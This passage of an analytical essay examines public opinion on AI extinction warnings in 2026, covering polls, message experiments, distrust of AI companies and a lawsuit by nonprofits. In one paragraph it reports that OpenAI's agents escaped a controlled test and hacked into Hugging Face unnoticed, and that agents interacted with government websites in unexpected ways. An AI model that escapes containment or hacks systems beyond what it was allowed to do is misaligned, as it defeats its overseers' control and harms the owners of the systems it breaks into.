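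Support for regulation was high before September too. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the public broadly favoured strong rules on AI but ranked the subject below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People who support rules in a poll may not vote on the issue. AI had become a key issue by the midterm elections of November 2026. Claims Journal attributes this to the local effects of data centres and the fear of job losses, neither of which has much to do with extinction.

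According to Sandman's seesaw, warnings this stark should have made ambivalent people less worried, but the polls show no sign of that. This is weak evidence against the seesaw, because Sandman's account concerns a meeting with one speaker, and Americans were also hearing the president argue the opposite.

The president's denial also does not seem to have persuaded most of his own voters. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. A pause had the support of 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters. Americans thus backed mitigation even though the president called the risk a hoax, which bears on the public-support claim. But the people in charge of the technology had admitted the risk, so this case does not show whether the public would back mitigation if nobody in charge admitted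 it.

### What happens when people hear the message

Experiments on AI warnings have mostly measured worry, and their results differ on how much effect a warning about extinction has. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI could kill everyone, spoke at Harvard University about the book he had co-written on the subject. The moderator, Kestin, then put counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after and matched both sets of answers for 89 people.

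The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose between bands, so this was a move of one band. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Those who had heard little about the subject changed most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

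The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimate of 50% was ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Part of the difference may come from the question, which asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. The event shows that a detailed argument can increase concern among people already interested. It did not test whether the audience trusted AI companies more for raising the subject, and the speaker did not represent an AI company.

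Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that such arguments work on the wider public. They think that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about events unlike anything in their own lives. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. They used the choices to judge which messages would be most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about extinction did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups.

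The method ranks messages against each other, so it can show that a message about children beats one about extinction, but not that the extinction message has no effect. Even the winning theme had a problem, because in focus groups people who worried about their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain and seldom connected the worry with politics. The paper also uses search data to argue that the 2023 statement failed to mobilise people. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the press reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. The search data are stronger evidence than the message test because they show what people did.

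Warnings of extinction might still do harm if they draw attention away from damage AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in 2026 that talk of extinction was again distracting from dangers such as the military use of AI.

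*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In one experiment, people who read them thought those harms would matter somewhat less, but the result was borderline after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the next experiment.

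People rated present harms as more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read. That fits Trippenbach's ranking and Quinnipiac's finding that people fear human misuse more than rogue machines. The experiment is good evidence that worries about present harms and extinction can coexist, at least for the few minutes after reading headlines. But the headlines were news stories, not statements by a company about its own products, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a warning affects the company's reputation.

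### Why people want rules but distrust the companies

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent standards and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 60% of respondents must hold both opinions, since 86 + 74 − 100 = 60. Distrust may be one reason for supporting mitigation, because someone who trusted the companies completely would have less reason to want outsiders to check them. The nuclear industry, by contrast, hoped that trust would lead people to accept its plants.

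One possible reason that years of frankness have not earned the companies more trust is that people suspect them of self-interest. Experts cited by ABC News said the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own regulation, just before the midterm elections and planned stock market listings that could make their investors a great deal of money. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, dismissed the calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, which would make the timing less suspicious.

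The polls suggest that this suspicion explains only part of the distrust. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Even if everyone in the second group distrusted the leaders, they would account for only 26 of the 74 percentage points of distrust in the Quinnipiac poll. Since only 24% in that poll trusted the leaders, about a quarter of Americans apparently think the leaders are sincere but still distrust them, though this estimate is rough because it combines two separate polls.

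A company that says its product may kill everyone is being honest, but it is also admitting that it lacks control. Confessing did little for perceived expertise in Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' experiments, and the AI companies also kept developing the products they had warned about.

The gap between what the companies say and what they do is therefore a more likely explanation for public distrust. The Reuters/Ipsos result that 73% thought companies had not gone far enough is consistent with this, as is the plaintiffs' complaint in the November lawsuit that no other industry may treat products that "could kill us all" as inevitable. Saeri and colleagues explain why a company might warn about AI and keep developing it. A developer that slows down alone loses business to its rivals, while everyone shares the gain in safety, so the firms with the most responsibility have the least incentive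 to act on it.

The companies had begun to show some restraint by the end of September. Amodei had promised to slow the development of the most advanced models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had recently paused training its own, and OpenAI said it had discussed a wider pause with Anthropic and Google. Quinnipiac's interviews ended on 27 September, two days before the White House agreement, so people had little time to notice these steps or judge whether they would last. The poll also asked about "the leaders of AI companies" as one group, so a firm that behaves well may share the reputation of those that do not. Separate questions about each company would be a better test, since they could show whether a developer that slows down gains trust that others do not.

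The third explanation is the run of incidents in 2026, which may have deepened the distrust but did not start it. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, at first without either company's knowledge, and agents from leading companies later interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. The Seismic Foundation had already found more distrust than trust a year earlier, and Pew's measure of concern had reached 52% in June. Answers to Quinnipiac's question on harm and good changed little from March to September.

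The hack is also the closest test so far of the trust claim, because something went wrong after the industry had warned that it might. If the claim is right, people who had heard the warnings should have been less surprised, as in the vaccine experiments. Poll answers barely changed between March and September, which is consistent with the claim. But the public may also have expected little of the companies already, or not connected the hack with daily life. Distinguishing these explanations would have required polls on trust in OpenAI in June and again in August, and ideally on trust in a company that had never warned anyone.

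Distrust of AI companies may have less to do with AI risk than with a wider grievance. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people on lower incomes worry more about AI, and that many of those surveyed described technological change as something that happens to them. They connect this with surveys in which less well-off people distrust institutions in general. If this is right, frank statements about extinction do little to change people's opinion of the companies, whose problem resembles the Energy Department's in Nevada.

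### The warnings in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The groups, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. They cited recent hacks by AI systems and the companies' own acknowledgements that the technology might destroy humanity. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports the main allegation, that the companies knowingly created a catastrophic risk.

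The warnings help the plaintiffs show that the companies acted "knowingly". These plaintiffs can quote the chief executives, whereas a plaintiff suing over an unforeseen danger has to argue about what the company should have realised. Their legal theory does not depend on a catastrophe having happened. They allege that the companies broke a California law on unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. The plaintiffs also allege that they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) puts bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline and leaves extinction out, as Trippenbach and colleagues would advise anyone trying to win over the public.

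TEPCO kept quiet partly because it feared this kind of lawsuit, and the AI companies now face one. The court has not ruled, so it is too early to say how much their candour will hurt them. A company that stayed quiet while its rivals spoke would probably still have been sued. The executives' remarks that Swenson quotes come from Amodei and Musk, yet the plaintiffs also sued Meta and Google, and half of their case rests on incidents they could have cited even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction.

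The ruling's effect on other companies may matter more than the verdict itself. If the judge rules for the plaintiffs mainly because of what the executives said, lawyers elsewhere will tell their clients to say less, and the public will learn less about dangers that only developers can see. If the ruling is based on the hacks, or on what the companies did after their warnings, lawyers will learn that a company should take precautions that match its statements before making them.
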